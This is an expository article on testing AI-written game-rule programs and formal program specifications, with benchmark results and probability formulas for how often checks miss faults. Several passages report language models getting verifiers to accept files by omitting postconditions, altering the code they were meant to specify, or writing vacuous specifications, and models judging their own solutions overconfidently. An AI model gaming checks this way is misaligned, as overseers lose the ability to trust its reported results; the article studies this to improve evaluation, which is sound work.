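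Aguilar Martín finally found a suitable game in the chess variant from Lehrach and colleagues' study. Each side has infantry, cavalry and a general on a five-by-five board, and capturing the opposing general wins. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak. If both generals are still alive after 100 moves, counting each player's moves separately, the side with more pieces wins instead of the game ending in a draw. Random players usually lose a general long before then, and the tiebreak decided only 76 of 3,000 random games, or about 2.5%. Skilled players survive much longer. Aguilar Martín says that the tiebreak decides roughly half of their games, but in his own measurements only 28% of them reached move 100 in one setting and 43% in another.

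The main experiment used a version of the game, written by hand, that left out the tiebreak. One planner searched over this version and its opponent searched over the true rules, each with 600 simulated continuations per move. The true rules decided who won. A planner without the tiebreak treats a game that reaches move 100 as a draw, so it will steer towards that move even when it is a piece down.

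This planner scored 40.4% over 2,400 games, with a draw counted as half a win. In a control of another 2,400 games, two planners with the true rules played each other with the same search budget and the same alternation of first moves, and the corresponding score was 49.5%. The missing rule therefore lowered the score by 9.1 percentage points (95% interval 6.5 to 11.7). The incomplete version was still right about more than 98% of the positions that its own planner visited, because the positions it got wrong were rare, even though they decided games.

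The hand-written version isolates the effect of one rule, but an AI didn't write it. Aguilar Martín therefore had GPT-5.4-mini write the program 20 times from rules that left out the tiebreak and 20 times from the complete rules. Each program had to agree with the true game on about 40 random playouts.

| Rules given to the model | Programs that passed | Score of those that passed | Loss compared with the control |
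|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tiebreak | 9 of 20 | 34.5% | 15.4 points |
| Complete | 20 of 20 | 47.1% | 2.4 points |

None of the sampled playouts for the nine programs that passed had triggered the tiebreak. In ten of the eleven failures, at least one playout had, and the program couldn't match it. The other program failed for an unrelated reason. The test therefore caught the missing tiebreak whenever a sampled playout triggered it. The programs written from complete rules also did slightly worse than the control, which suggests that the AI's code had other small flaws, but most of the loss came from the missing tiebreak.

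### Expected harm

These results suggest a simple formula. Suppose a program lacks a rule, and each random playout has probability *r* of triggering it. One such playout is enough to reveal a mismatch and fail the program. The chance that a single playout doesn't trigger the rule is 1 − *r*, so the chance that none of *N* independent playouts does is (1 − *r*)^*N*. If the program escapes in this way, the missing rule costs *c* in play. If it doesn't, nobody uses the program and there is no cost. Therefore

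expected harm = *c* × (1 − *r*)^*N*.

With *r* = 0.025 and *N* = 40, a faulty program goes undetected 36% of the time, or in about 7 of 20 samples. In the experiment, 10 of the 20 samples missed the tiebreak, which is within the range expected by chance.

The next table uses the measured cost of 9.1 percentage points and shows the expected loss, also in percentage points:

| How often random play triggers the rule | *N* = 20 | *N* = 40 | *N* = 100 | *N* = 1,000 |
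|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 2.5% | 5.5 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| 0.1% | 8.9 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 3.3 |

A hundred playouts with random players are very likely to trigger a rule like the tiebreak at least once, but unlikely to trigger a rule that comes up once in a thousand games. To bring the chance of missing the rule below 5%, a developer would need about 120 playouts for the tiebreak and 3,000 for the rarer rule.

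The playouts have to be new, because replaying the same 40 after every repair doesn't increase *N*. But drawing a fresh sample each time can let a faulty program pass by luck if the developer stops at the first pass. In another of Aguilar Martín's experiments, each sample had 120 playouts, so a program without the tiebreak had a 4.6% chance of passing on any one attempt. With up to seven attempts allowed, its chance of eventually passing rose to 28%. Six of the 20 programs that GPT-5.4-mini wrote passed this way.

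(1 − *r*)^*N* follows from the laws of probability, but *c* has to be measured, though Aguilar Martín proves an upper limit on it. If a planner plays the same game twice with the same random numbers, once searching with the true rules and once with the faulty ones, the two games are identical until the search reaches a position where the rules differ. The results can therefore differ only in games where the search reaches such a position, and then by at most one win, so *c* is no larger than the probability that this happens during a game.

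The table also assumes that *c* stays the same as *r* changes. The chess variant offers some support for this. As Aguilar Martín raised the tiebreak's limit from 30 moves to 100, the share of random games that reached it fell from 44% to 7%, while the share of skilled games stayed between 18% and 28%, with no clear trend. This needn't hold elsewhere, and *c* will usually be smaller for a rule that skilled players also rarely meet. Aguilar Martín's table of expected harm rounds *c* to 12 points, so its figures are about a third higher than those above.

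### Why examples did not restore the rule

If no sampled playout triggers the tiebreak, a program with it and a program without it give identical answers on the sample. A learner, human or machine, can't tell from those moves which program is right and would have to know or guess the rule from somewhere else.

The language models failed even when the sample included moves that depended on the rule. Aguilar Martín collected 54 moves from real games in which the tiebreak applied, gave them to GPT-5.4 and its mini version, and allowed 12 rounds of repair. Both programs stalled at 95.9% accuracy, and neither contained the rule. With 120 artificial positions, the larger model's program fell to 0.4% accuracy, because repairs made to fit positions that can't occur in play damaged parts that had been right. As a control, he added the missing sentence to the rules, and the first program was correct.

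He ran each of these attempts only once, so a larger experiment is more convincing. In it, he gave both models 40 to 200 playouts at a time, with new playouts after each repair. All 120 resulting programs lacked the tiebreak. But Aguilar Martín then found that his set-up had hidden most of the evidence from the models. Long error messages were cut off before they showed the correct result, and the prompt displayed only the first 30 moves of the sample, so it could never show move 100.

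After fixing the error messages, he repeated the experiment 12 times. The messages now showed, for example, that the true game awarded a win where the program gave a draw. None of the 12 programs ended up with the tiebreak. Nine were correct in every other respect and stopped at about 99.9%. These 12 runs are the best evidence that the problem lies with the models, because in the earlier runs the models may have missed the tiebreak only because the error messages didn't show it.

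Even so, it may be wrong to say that the models failed to infer the rule, because they had a written rulebook as well as examples, and the two disagreed. In one test, Claude Sonnet looked at the mismatched positions and concluded that its draw at move 100 already matched the specification. A programmer might do the same if they assumed that the rulebook was right and the recorded games were faulty. Aguilar Martín calls the models' behaviour translation rather than inference, and leaves open whether stronger models would behave differently. A failed test may therefore reveal a gap in the rules that the AI won't repair unless the developer tells it the missing rule.

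### Hidden information

In games with hidden information, such as card games, a program can handle every move correctly and still misrepresent what the players know. The usual test compares complete positions, so it never calls the functions that compute what a player can see or infer. Aguilar Martín showed this with a version of noughts and crosses that hides the centre square from both players. When the rules given to GPT-5.4 didn't specify which square was hidden, its program scored 100% on moves but gave the right view of the board only 2% of the time.

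Testing the inference function separately solves that problem, but this test can have the same weakness as the test of moves. Aguilar Martín designed a game called Beacon as an extreme example. Each player has a secret number, 0 or 1, and chooses 0 or 1 on every turn. The safe choice is their own number on the first turn, the other number on the second, and so on in alternation. An unsafe choice loses immediately. After eight safe turns each, the players guess each other's number, and a player wins if only their guess is right. The guess should be easy, since a single safe move reveals the number.

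A random game reaches the guessing stage only if all 16 choices are safe, a 1 in 65,536 chance. Players who know the rules always reach it. Aguilar Martín wrote an inference function that was correct until the guessing stage and then reported the opposite number. He tested it on 2,000 random games, and it matched the true game in all 8,156 comparisons. The planner that used it lost all 1,200 of its games, while two planners with the correct function drew every time.

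Beacon is an artificial game with a deliberately planted error, so it can't show how often AI-written programs fail like this. It does show that a high pass rate on random games offers no general guarantee. Ordinary poker seems much safer. In Leduc poker, a small version with six cards, skilled players mostly stay in situations that random players also reach, because long sequences of raises are rarely good play. A sample of 8,000 random games included every situation that Aguilar Martín observed in skilled play.

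### Sampling from skilled play

The obvious remedy is to include skilled players in the test. In Beacon, Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between planners using the true rules. That game reached the guessing stage, and the test found four mismatches and rejected the function.

The formula extends easily to a mixed sample. If a skilled playout triggers the rule with probability *s*, and the test uses *N* random playouts and *M* skilled ones, a faulty program escapes with probability

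(1 − *r*)^*N* × (1 − *s*)^*M*.

Suppose *r* is 2.5%, as for the tiebreak, and *s* is 10%. The program's error goes undetected 36% of the time with 40 random playouts, but only 7% of the time with 20 random and 20 skilled playouts. The random playouts are still useful because they may reach positions that a particular planner avoids.

The pass mark also matters. When Aguilar Martín added skilled games to the sample for the chess variant, about two moves involved the tiebreak, and the faulty program's accuracy fell only to 99.96%. A test that requires 100% accuracy would reject the program, but one that allows a few errors in a thousand wouldn't. Lehrach and colleagues included tree-search players in their 10,000 test moves, but used the moves to estimate average accuracy. For a program like the one for backgammon, checking which rule each mismatch involves would be more informative.

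Aguilar Martín took the skilled playouts from a planner with access to the true rules, so that a faulty program couldn't steer the test away from its own errors. A developer who has only a few recorded games can't do this, but could still let the AI's program play in the real game and count the results. That takes far more games, roughly 240 to detect a 9-point loss with 80% reliability, and the developer couldn't tell from the score alone which rule was missing.

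## What does it show when a verifier accepts an AI-written specification?

A verifier covers every allowed input, so it can't miss a rare case the way a sample of playouts can miss a rare rule. But it only checks a program against the specification in the same file. When an AI writes both, the easiest way to get the file accepted is to specify very little. Wang and colleagues compared about 7,000 accepted specifications with trusted versions and could prove only 47% of them equivalent.

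### How a program becomes a set of formulas

Suppose a function should return the smallest number in an array *a*. Its precondition is that the array isn't empty, and its postcondition is that the result *m* is no larger than any element. The function starts with *m* = *a*[0], goes through the other elements in order, and updates *m* whenever it finds a smaller number.

A deductive verifier such as Dafny or Verus translates a program and its specification into *proof obligations*, formulas that together imply that the program meets the specification. It then passes these formulas to an SMT solver.

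Loops make this harder, because the number of repetitions depends on the input. The author of the program therefore has to supply a *loop invariant*, a statement that is true when the loop starts and stays true after every repetition. Let *i* be the next position to examine. A suitable invariant is that *m* is no larger than any element before position *i*. The main obligations are then:

1. **Start.** When *m* = *a*[0] and *i* = 1, the invariant holds.
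2. **Step.** If *m* ≤ *a*[*j*] for every *j* < *i*, and *m*′ is the smaller of *m* and *a*[*i*], then *m*′ ≤ *a*[*j*] for every *j* < *i* + 1.
3. **End.** When *i* reaches the length of the array, the invariant implies the postcondition.

The verifier also has to show that *a*[0] exists, which follows from the precondition. The solver proves the second obligation by searching for numbers that would make it false. There are none, so the step is valid for arrays of any length.

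The verifier accepts this file, but the specification is too weak because, like the earlier one for the largest number in an array, it doesn't require *m* to be in the array. This matters even though the program is correct. When the verifier checks another function that calls this one, it uses this function's specification, not its code, so it can't prove anything that depends on *m* being in the array. It would also still accept the file if someone replaced the code with a version that returned a number smaller than every element.

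### Cheap ways to get accepted

If a person supplies the specification, the AI has to write a program that meets it. An AI that writes both can also get the verifier to accept them by weakening the postcondition, strengthening the precondition, or changing the program to suit the specification. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens in Java, using 14,936 specifications that a verifier had accepted. Six language models, from CodeLlama to Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote about 95% of them, and two older non-AI tools wrote the rest.

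Of the accepted specifications, 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the model had returned the original Java method with no specification, which left the verifier almost nothing to prove. One combination of model and prompt reached a 38.5% acceptance rate on 662 methods entirely in this way. In another 5.6% of the accepted specifications, the model had altered the code it was supposed to describe.

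A verifier can also accept a specification because its precondition excludes every valid input. Houdini, an older tool, generates many candidate conditions from templates and deletes those that the verifier can disprove. It had the highest acceptance rate in the study, 94.2% on a set of 120 methods. But a verifier assumes preconditions are true and never disproves them, so Houdini kept preconditions that contradicted each other. In 90.7% of its accepted specifications that had a postcondition, the precondition excluded every valid input. The problem therefore comes from using acceptance as the goal, and isn't specific to language models.

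Most weak specifications are less obvious. One method in the study swaps the case of a letter and leaves any other character unchanged. An AI-written specification for it required only that a lowercase letter become some capital letter, so a method that turned every lowercase letter into Q would also pass. The specification's precondition also excluded characters such as "+", which the method handles correctly. Fixing the specification requires strengthening the postcondition and weakening the precondition, but the verifier's acceptance does not reveal either problem.

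### Comparison by implication

If someone has written a trusted specification for the same task, a verifier can compare it with the AI's version. Wang and colleagues did this for 762 Rust tasks. They combined four systems for generating verified code with five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-Reasoner, in 18 set-ups. None of the models is close to the current frontier. The verifier, Verus, accepted 7,134 files, but 53 of them didn't contain a working version of the function they were meant to verify, which left 7,081.

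The researchers first looked for vacuous specifications by asking Verus to prove either that the precondition is always false or that the postcondition is always true. This check found only 104 files, or about 1.5%. It would miss the specification for the minimum above, because that specification rules out some outputs.

The more demanding check uses four implications. Let *P* and *Q* be the precondition and postcondition that the AI wrote, and *P*₀ and *Q*₀ those of the reference:

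| Implication | Meaning | If it is false, then relative to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| *P*₀ ⇒ *P* | The AI's version allows every input that the reference allows | The AI's precondition is too strong |
| *Q* ⇒ *Q*₀ | The reference accepts every output that the AI's version accepts | The AI's postcondition is too weak |
| *P* ⇒ *P*₀ | The reference allows every input that the AI's version allows | The AI's precondition is too weak |
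| *Q*₀ ⇒ *Q* | The AI's version accepts every output that the reference accepts | The AI's postcondition is too strong |

If the first two are true, any program that meets the AI's specification also meets the reference specification. If all four are true, the two specifications are equivalent.

One of the tasks is to return a shortest list from a non-empty collection *S*. The reference specification requires the result to be in *S* and to have the smallest length of any list in *S*. The AI's version omits the first requirement. If *S* consists of the lists [1, 2] and [3], the reference accepts only [3], but the AI's version also accepts [9].

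Both versions require *S* to be non-empty, so the first and third implications are true. The fourth is true because any output that meets both of the reference's requirements must meet the length requirement. However, the output [9] satisfies *Q* but not *Q*₀, so the second implication is false and the AI's postcondition is too weak. Verus accepted the file anyway, because the program in it did return a list from *S*.

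### Between 47% and 76%

Wang and colleagues also tried concrete test cases on each specification, including right outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs. Combining these tests with the other two checks gives the following picture of the 7,081 accepted files:

| Result | Share of accepted files |
|---|---|
| Passed all three checks | 42% |
| Failed a test case or had a provably vacuous clause | 24% |
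| Failed only because Verus couldn't prove an implication | 29% |
| Showed no fault, but some checks didn't finish | 4% |

The third row is hard to interpret because a failed proof doesn't show that an implication is false. The comparison can also be too strict, because it compares postconditions on all inputs, including those that both preconditions exclude. One AI-written specification failed only because of how its postcondition applied to an empty array, which its function never receives.

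Between 47% and about 76% of the accepted specifications therefore match their references. Verus proved 47% equivalent, and there is no concrete evidence of a fault in about 76%. The 47% is higher than the 42% in the table mainly because some specifications that Verus proved equivalent had unfinished tests.

The tests rejected 23.6% of the accepted files, but passing them was weak evidence of a match. Of the specifications that passed, Verus could prove only 63.2% equivalent to their references. Part of the gap comes from postconditions that are too strong. Suppose the program for the shortest-list task always returns the first shortest list in the collection, and the AI's specification requires the first one, while the reference allows any shortest list. If the tests take their expected answers from a program that also returns the first one, no test will expose the difference. In a separate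 experiment, the researchers altered specifications in known ways. The tests caught 82% of the 943 altered versions, but none of the 72 with a stronger postcondition.

Acceptance is some evidence that a specification matches the reference. In accepted files, 46.8% of the specifications were provably equivalent to the reference, compared with 14.5% in files that passed the name and type checks but failed at the proof stage. Acceptance rates are much less useful for comparing systems. In the same system, DeepSeek-Reasoner's acceptance rate was 24 percentage points higher than Llama 4 Maverick's, but there was no clear difference in how many of their specifications matched the references. With GPT-4o, the system with the higher acceptance rate also produced more vacuous postconditions (12.6% compared with 0.4%).

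### Getting a definite answer

An older way to measure a specification is to introduce small faults into the program and count how many of the faulty versions fail to verify. This method also treats a failed proof as if it were evidence of a fault. Misu and colleagues examined the failures that produced such scores for 55 specifications. Only 27% of the failures occurred because the postcondition ruled out the faulty program's behaviour. In 32%, the verifier timed out, and most of the rest were unrelated failures in the altered code.

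Their own method avoids the ambiguity by considering one case at a time. It replaces the body of the Java method with a fixed input and output, then uses the verifier to try to prove that the specification accepts this case and, separately, that the specification rejects it. The case counts only if one of the two proofs succeeds. By this measure, 35.6% of the accepted specifications had a postcondition that accepted at least three quarters of the correct outputs and rejected at least three quarters of the wrong ones. This figure is approximate. When two PhD students judged 100 of the specifications by hand, they agreed with the automatic verdict on 67.

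The researchers then tested more recent coding agents, with and without these scores as feedback. They gave each agent 120 methods from each of two benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of methods for which the verifier accepted the specification, and the percentage for which it was also adequate by the three-quarters standard:

| Agent and benchmark | Accepted, verifier only | Adequate, verifier only | Accepted, with scores | Adequate, with scores |
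|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, SpecGenBench | 88 | 60 | 88 | 75 |
| Codex with GPT-6.1 Sol, FormalBench | 74 | 25 | 69 | 41 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, SpecGenBench | 86 | 52 | 74 | 62 |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, FormalBench | 68 | 23 | 45 | 28 |

Verifiers also accept inadequate specifications from newer models. With only a verifier to guide it, Codex got 74% of its FormalBench specifications accepted, but only a third of those were adequate. The measure of adequacy underrates some specifications, such as those for methods that modify an array in place, so the true share of adequate ones may be higher.

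Claude Code's results also show why acceptance is a poor target. With the extra feedback, its specifications improved (though the gain on FormalBench could be due to chance), but its acceptance rate fell on both benchmarks. A stronger postcondition is harder to prove, and each agent had only ten tool calls per task. An evaluation that counted only accepted files would have missed the improvement and shown a decline.

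### When the reference is wrong

A comparison with a reference can also fail because of a mistake in the reference. In 42.5% of the files where at least one implication failed, Wang and colleagues could prove that the AI's specification was at least as strict as the reference. Some of these specifications may be too strict, but others include a requirement that the reference should have had.

To find such references, the researchers looked for tasks where several models had written specifications that were stricter in the same way. They also looked for references that were vacuous or that a vacuous specification could satisfy. This gave them 61 references to review, and they judged 36 of these to be probably defective:

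- 20 omitted a requirement,
- 7 stated a condition incorrectly,
- 6 were vacuous,
- 3 concerned a property that a Verus specification can't express.

The 61 references weren't a random sample, so these figures don't show how common defects are among all 762. The reviewers also compared each reference with its program, not with the original task, so they call the defects "candidates".

One defective reference was for finding the smallest number in an array, and had the same gap as the example at the start of this section. It required the result to be no larger than any element, but not to be in the array. According to a comment in the file, the gap came from a translation from Dafny. Five models had written 11 accepted specifications for this task, and all of them failed the comparison because they included the missing requirement. When the researchers added the requirement to the reference,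 ten became provably equivalent to it. The eleventh was the one that failed because of the empty array.

Agreement between models is a good reason to recheck a reference, but it doesn't settle whether the reference is correct, since several models can misread a task in the same way. Checking that a specification is equivalent to the reference can also miss a defect they share. In 17 accepted files, the AI's specification had a vacuous clause but was provably equivalent to the reference, because the reference had the same fault.

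### Why most C functions fail

A low acceptance rate doesn't mean that the specifications are bad, because a verifier can reject a good specification when the proof hints are missing or wrong. VeriFast, a verifier for C and other languages that tracks which parts of memory a function may use, requires users to write many such hints in addition to the precondition and postcondition. For example, a 16-line function that appends an item to a linked list needs 34 lines of annotations.

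In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave 303 C functions to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. They described each function's intended behaviour in three ways, once in English and twice in VeriFast's language with different amounts of detail. VeriFast verified only 31.4% of the 2,727 results, and only 11.4% of those for functions with loops.

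However, in 92% of the results the preconditions and postconditions were equivalent to the intended ones or stronger. The researchers repaired 354 of the failed results by hand and classified the 1,652 errors they found. Only 6% were logical mistakes, such as a loop invariant that was too weak. Another 71% were problems with the proof hints, such as a missing instruction to expand a definition, and 23% were errors of syntax or type. Most of the rejections are therefore weak evidence that the model misunderstood what the function should do.

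About one in eight of the results that started from English descriptions had weakened preconditions or postconditions, compared with one in 900 of those that started from a formal specification. Of the 116 weakened results, 114 came from English descriptions. The exact numbers are uncertain because the researchers often disagreed about what the English descriptions meant.

Preserving a specification is also only as useful as the specification. In the study, the specification for the linked-list function requires both the input and the output to be lists without cycles. It doesn't mention the new item, so a function that returned the list unchanged would meet it.

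### Specification, code and proof together

In several benchmarks, a model starts from an informal task and produces a specification, a program and a proof. A high score means different things on each benchmark because they use different methods to evaluate the specification.

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 154 tasks from an annual program verification competition, each to be solved in seven verification tools. A solution passes if the tool reports no errors. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.6% of the time on its first attempt and 9.4% within five attempts, when it received error messages after each failure. Many of the failed solutions didn't compile.

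Even these scores are generous, because a solution can pass without its specification fitting the task. The researchers therefore asked each model to judge whether its own successful solutions matched the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's pass rate was 8.0%, or 3.6% counting only the solutions it judged to match. With CBMC, a tool for checking C programs, GPT-4o judged only five of its 31 successful solutions to match. These judgments aren't a reliable substitute for a reference, and o3-mini seemed overconfident about its own solutions.

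In an easier version of the benchmark, the models completed partial solutions. They did slightly better at filling in a missing specification (9.5%) than a missing program (9.3%), and worst at filling in loop invariants and other proof hints (6.3%). Deng and colleagues suggest that models are best at working out what a program is supposed to do. A simpler explanation is that a model can fill in a missing specification with a weak one, whereas a missing program has to meet the specification already in the file.

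Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, score the three parts separately on 189 tasks in Lean. The specification has to agree with a reference, and the benchmark uses test cases to judge this automatically. Lean checks the proofs. The first version reported results for o4-mini, and the version of *VERINA* published in 2026 reports results for o3:

| Model | Correct programs | Specifications that agree with the reference | Successful proofs |
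|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 61.4% | 51.0% | 3.6% |
| o3 | 72.6% | 52.3% | 4.9% |

These figures are for a single attempt. With 64 rounds of corrections based on Lean's error messages, the success rate for proofs rose to 22.2%.

*CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is stricter about specifications. For each of its 161 problems, the model must write a specification that matches a reference it can't see, then write a program in Lean and prove that the program meets the specification. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) points out that when a score depends on a proof of agreement with a single reference, any flaw in that reference can make the score wrong.

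The same paper reports that, as of May 2026, later work on CLEVER had attempted only part of the task: proving the correctness of programs that GPT-5.2 had already written and people had checked. Goedel-Code-Prover, a specialised system, proved 54.0% of the programs correct, and general reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. These results don't suggest that CLEVER was close to saturation, and they don't measure how well a model writes the specifications.

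*VeriBench* starts from existing Python functions or their documentation and requires a Lean program, unit tests, theorems about the program and proofs. The 2026 version has 452 tasks and combines the stages into one score, so that a weak result at any stage lowers it. GAVEL's scoring rule for board games uses a harmonic mean for the same purpose.

Newer results also show a large gap between writing programs and proving them correct, but the proof scores go out of date quickly. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports that nine models in the original study by Bursuc and colleagues together solved 25.4% of the VERINA tasks when given the specification. On VeriContest, a set of 946 Rust programming problems from May 2026, the initial success rates were 92.2% for writing code and 14.0% for proving supplied code correct, according to *Solving VeriContest with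 a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). That paper's title implies that the 14.0% proof rate has already been surpassed.

Better proofs would raise the scores on all of these benchmarks without necessarily improving the specifications. On VerifyThisBench, a model that proved everything it wrote could score 100% with specifications that require almost nothing of the program. VERINA and CLEVER would catch most of those, but only where their reference specifications require more. *VeriEquivBench* (Zeng et al., 2026) uses an equivalence score that doesn't need a reference. This avoids the risk of a faulty reference, but leaves no independent statement of what the program should do.

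## Can test cases show whether a specification says what was meant?

Without a reference specification, a checker can still compare an AI's specification with test cases. Someone lists inputs and outputs and marks each as acceptable or not, and the checker tests whether the specification gives the same verdicts. Programmers often have such cases already, and a user who can't read Dafny can usually say whether a particular answer is the one they wanted. But the cases have to include invalid inputs and wrong outputs, which ordinary test suites mostly lack. In one benchmark, leaving these out would have raised GPT-5.3-Codex's score from 58% to 77%.

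### Four groups of cases

Agarwal and colleagues explain the method with a search problem. A program receives a sorted array and a number *k*. It must return the leftmost position of *k*, counting from zero, or −1 if *k* isn't there. A faithful specification allows valid inputs, excludes invalid ones, accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Each of these requirements needs its own group of cases, as four faulty specifications show:

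| Group of cases | Faulty specification | Case that exposes it | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inputs | Requires each number to be larger than the one before | It excludes [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], which is sorted | Precondition too strong |
| Invalid inputs | Checks only the length of the array | It allows [3, 2, 3], which isn't sorted | Precondition too weak |
| Right outputs | Requires a position where *k* occurs | For *k* = 24 in the first array, it rejects the right answer, −1 | Postcondition too strong |
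| Wrong outputs | Accepts any position where *k* occurs | For *k* = 20 in the first array, it accepts 3, but the leftmost position is 1 | Postcondition too weak |

A test suite made only of valid inputs and correct outputs can't distinguish a faithful specification from one that allows every input and accepts every output, because both would pass every test.

A verifier may not catch these faults either. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) shows three postconditions that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote for one program in different attempts. One was too weak, one too strong and one correct. Dafny accepted the program with all three, and only the tests distinguished them. The system therefore adds negative tests to each accepted file one at a time and reruns Dafny after each. If Dafny still accepts the file, the model has to try again.

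### Making a specification run

A specification is a logical statement, and a computer can't always run it. For example, a specification might say "*x* is the product of two whole numbers greater than 1". A program that tried every pair of numbers would never stop if *x* were prime. But neither factor can be larger than *x*, so adding that limit makes the search finite.

Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates specifications into ordinary Rust code. It turns a statement about every position in an array into a loop that checks each one, and it requires explicit limits on the numbers involved. For each test case, the checker first uses Verus to try to prove that the specification accepts or rejects the case. If neither proof succeeds, it runs the translated code.

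When a specification can't be run as code, each test case has to be checked with a proof. In *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) had six models write specifications in Rocq for 164 Python exercises. Gemini 3 Pro Preview then tried to prove that each specification accepted every correct output, about 756 per exercise, with three attempts per proof. Gemini's own specifications had the highest pass rate, 28.05%, and DeepSeek-V3.1's had the lowest, 1.22%.

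These low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of the proofs and of Rocq's notation. Experts had written a specification for each exercise, and Gemini could complete the proofs for only 30.49% of those. By this measure, its own specifications were about as good as the experts'. Of DeepSeek's specifications, 92% didn't compile, so they never reached the proof stage.

Researchers have debated executable specifications since the 1980s. An executable specification is easier to check against what people want, but one that doesn't have to run can be more general and needn't follow a particular algorithm. *AuXSpec* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds. Each problem in its Lean dataset has a declarative postcondition for proofs and an executable one for tests, along with a proof that the two agree on every valid input. Lean derived the executable version automatically for about a third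 of the 3,037 problems, and a language model wrote the rest.

The proof of agreement matters because testing the executable version doesn't check the declarative version if the two differ. When the researchers attempted the proofs, they found errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and a review by AI judges. In 19 of them, the error was in the declarative postcondition, which the tests never run. Agarwal and colleagues skip this step because the proof can fail even when the translated code is good enough for testing.

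### Verus-SpecGym

Agarwal and colleagues built a benchmark of 581 tasks from Codeforces, a programming contest website. Codeforces' official tests provide valid inputs and right outputs. Most of the invalid inputs and wrong outputs come from "hacks", in which competitors propose an input that they think will make another competitor's program fail, after that program has passed the official tests. If Codeforces decides that the input violates the problem's rules, the benchmark adds it to the invalid inputs. Otherwise, Codeforces runs the program on the input and judges the output, which the benchmark adds to the right or wrong outputs.

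The wrong outputs are therefore mistakes by programs that had already passed the official tests, so they are harder to reject than random answers. On average, a task has 80 valid inputs, 21 invalid inputs, 78 right outputs and 55 wrong outputs. The AI agents could run Verus and saw three sample cases, none of them an invalid input or a wrong output. They had 75 minutes and $2.50 per task. A specification had to pass every case to count as correct:

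| Model | Passed valid inputs and right outputs | Passed all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 76.6% | 57.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.7% | 51.1% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 29.1% | 25.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.8% | 24.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 24.8% | 21.5% |

The last three are open models, and many of their specifications didn't compile. Their scores therefore partly measure how well they know Verus.

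When GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a faulty specification, it could often still program a correct solution to the problem. Of 187 problems where its specification had failed and each input had only one right output, it wrote a correct Python program for 153. It was also inconsistent, solving 75.6% of the problems at least once in three runs of the whole benchmark but only 34.8% every time.

One problem asks for the whole numbers in a range to be split into pairs whose members share no factor greater than 1. GPT-5.3-Codex's postcondition required only that the numbers in a pair weren't both even. For the range 3 to 6, a hacked program paired 3 with 6, and the postcondition accepted this answer even though both numbers are divisible by 3.

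In another problem, the input is a list of rectangles, and the problem guarantees that all of them, except possibly one, share a point. Both GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini left this guarantee out of the precondition. A verifier would then have to cover inputs for which the task may be impossible, so it couldn't prove a correct program correct.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a task has *T* cases in a group, and *F* of them expose a fault in the specification. If the checker uses only *m* of the cases, chosen at random, the chance that it finds the fault is

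1 − C(*T* − *F*, *m*) / C(*T*, *m*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. With 80 cases, 4 of which expose the fault, the chance is 69% for a sample of 20 and 94% for a sample of 40.

Agarwal and colleagues used this formula to estimate what the models would have scored with fewer cases. With no cases, every specification passes. The scores fall steeply over the first few cases and hardly change after about 25 to 50 per group. This suggests that more cases of the same kind would make little difference to the scores, but the tests would still miss a fault that none of the hacks targeted. In VerusEval, too, many specifications that passed their tests weren't provably equivalent to the reference.

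No scores for newer models on Verus-SpecGym seem to be available, but *AuXSpec* reports some on other benchmarks. On 300 problems from the paper's own dataset, Claude Opus 5 wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 57.7% of the problems, and on at least one of four attempts for 81.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 29.8% and 59.7%. These figures aren't comparable with the ones above, because the specifications are in Lean and AI judges also have to approve them. On VERINA, where o3 had scored 52.3%, Claude Opus 5 scored 77.8%. Newer models therefore seem better at writing specifications, although they still make many mistakes.

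### Language models as judges

In Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex judge 527 specifications it had written, all of which compiled. The test cases had found faults in 191 of them, and GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 (26%) of the faulty ones.

The judge was still somewhat useful. The share of specifications known to be faulty fell from 36% before its review to 14% among those it approved. It also rejected 26 of the 336 specifications that had passed every test. Agarwal and colleagues count these as the judge's mistakes, but some may have faults that the tests missed. A human would have to review them to find out.

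A judge that sees the requirement and the specification together may read the intended meaning into a faulty formula. In *claimcheck*, Amster and Baker (2026) split the check between two models. One translates the specification back into English without seeing the requirement, and the other decides whether the translation and the requirement mean the same thing. They also provide 3,234 labelled pairs of requirements and formal statements, in Dafny, Lean, Isabelle and Rocq, for evaluating such judges.

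### When the precondition is missing

Leaving out invalid inputs has an even larger effect in *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025). The researchers gave language models the descriptions of 164 Python functions. One prompt asked only for a postcondition, and the other also asked for a precondition. They checked the resulting specifications against an average of 775 tests per function, then gave CrossHair, a tool that searches for inputs that break a program, 60 seconds to find a counterexample. A counterexample could be an invalid input that the specification allowed, or a valid input for which the specification rejected a correct program's output.

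| Model and prompt | Passed the tests | No counterexample found |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, postcondition only | 75.9% | 13.4% |
| GPT-4o, both conditions | 80.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5, postcondition only | 86.6% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5, both conditions | 89.0% | 81.1% |

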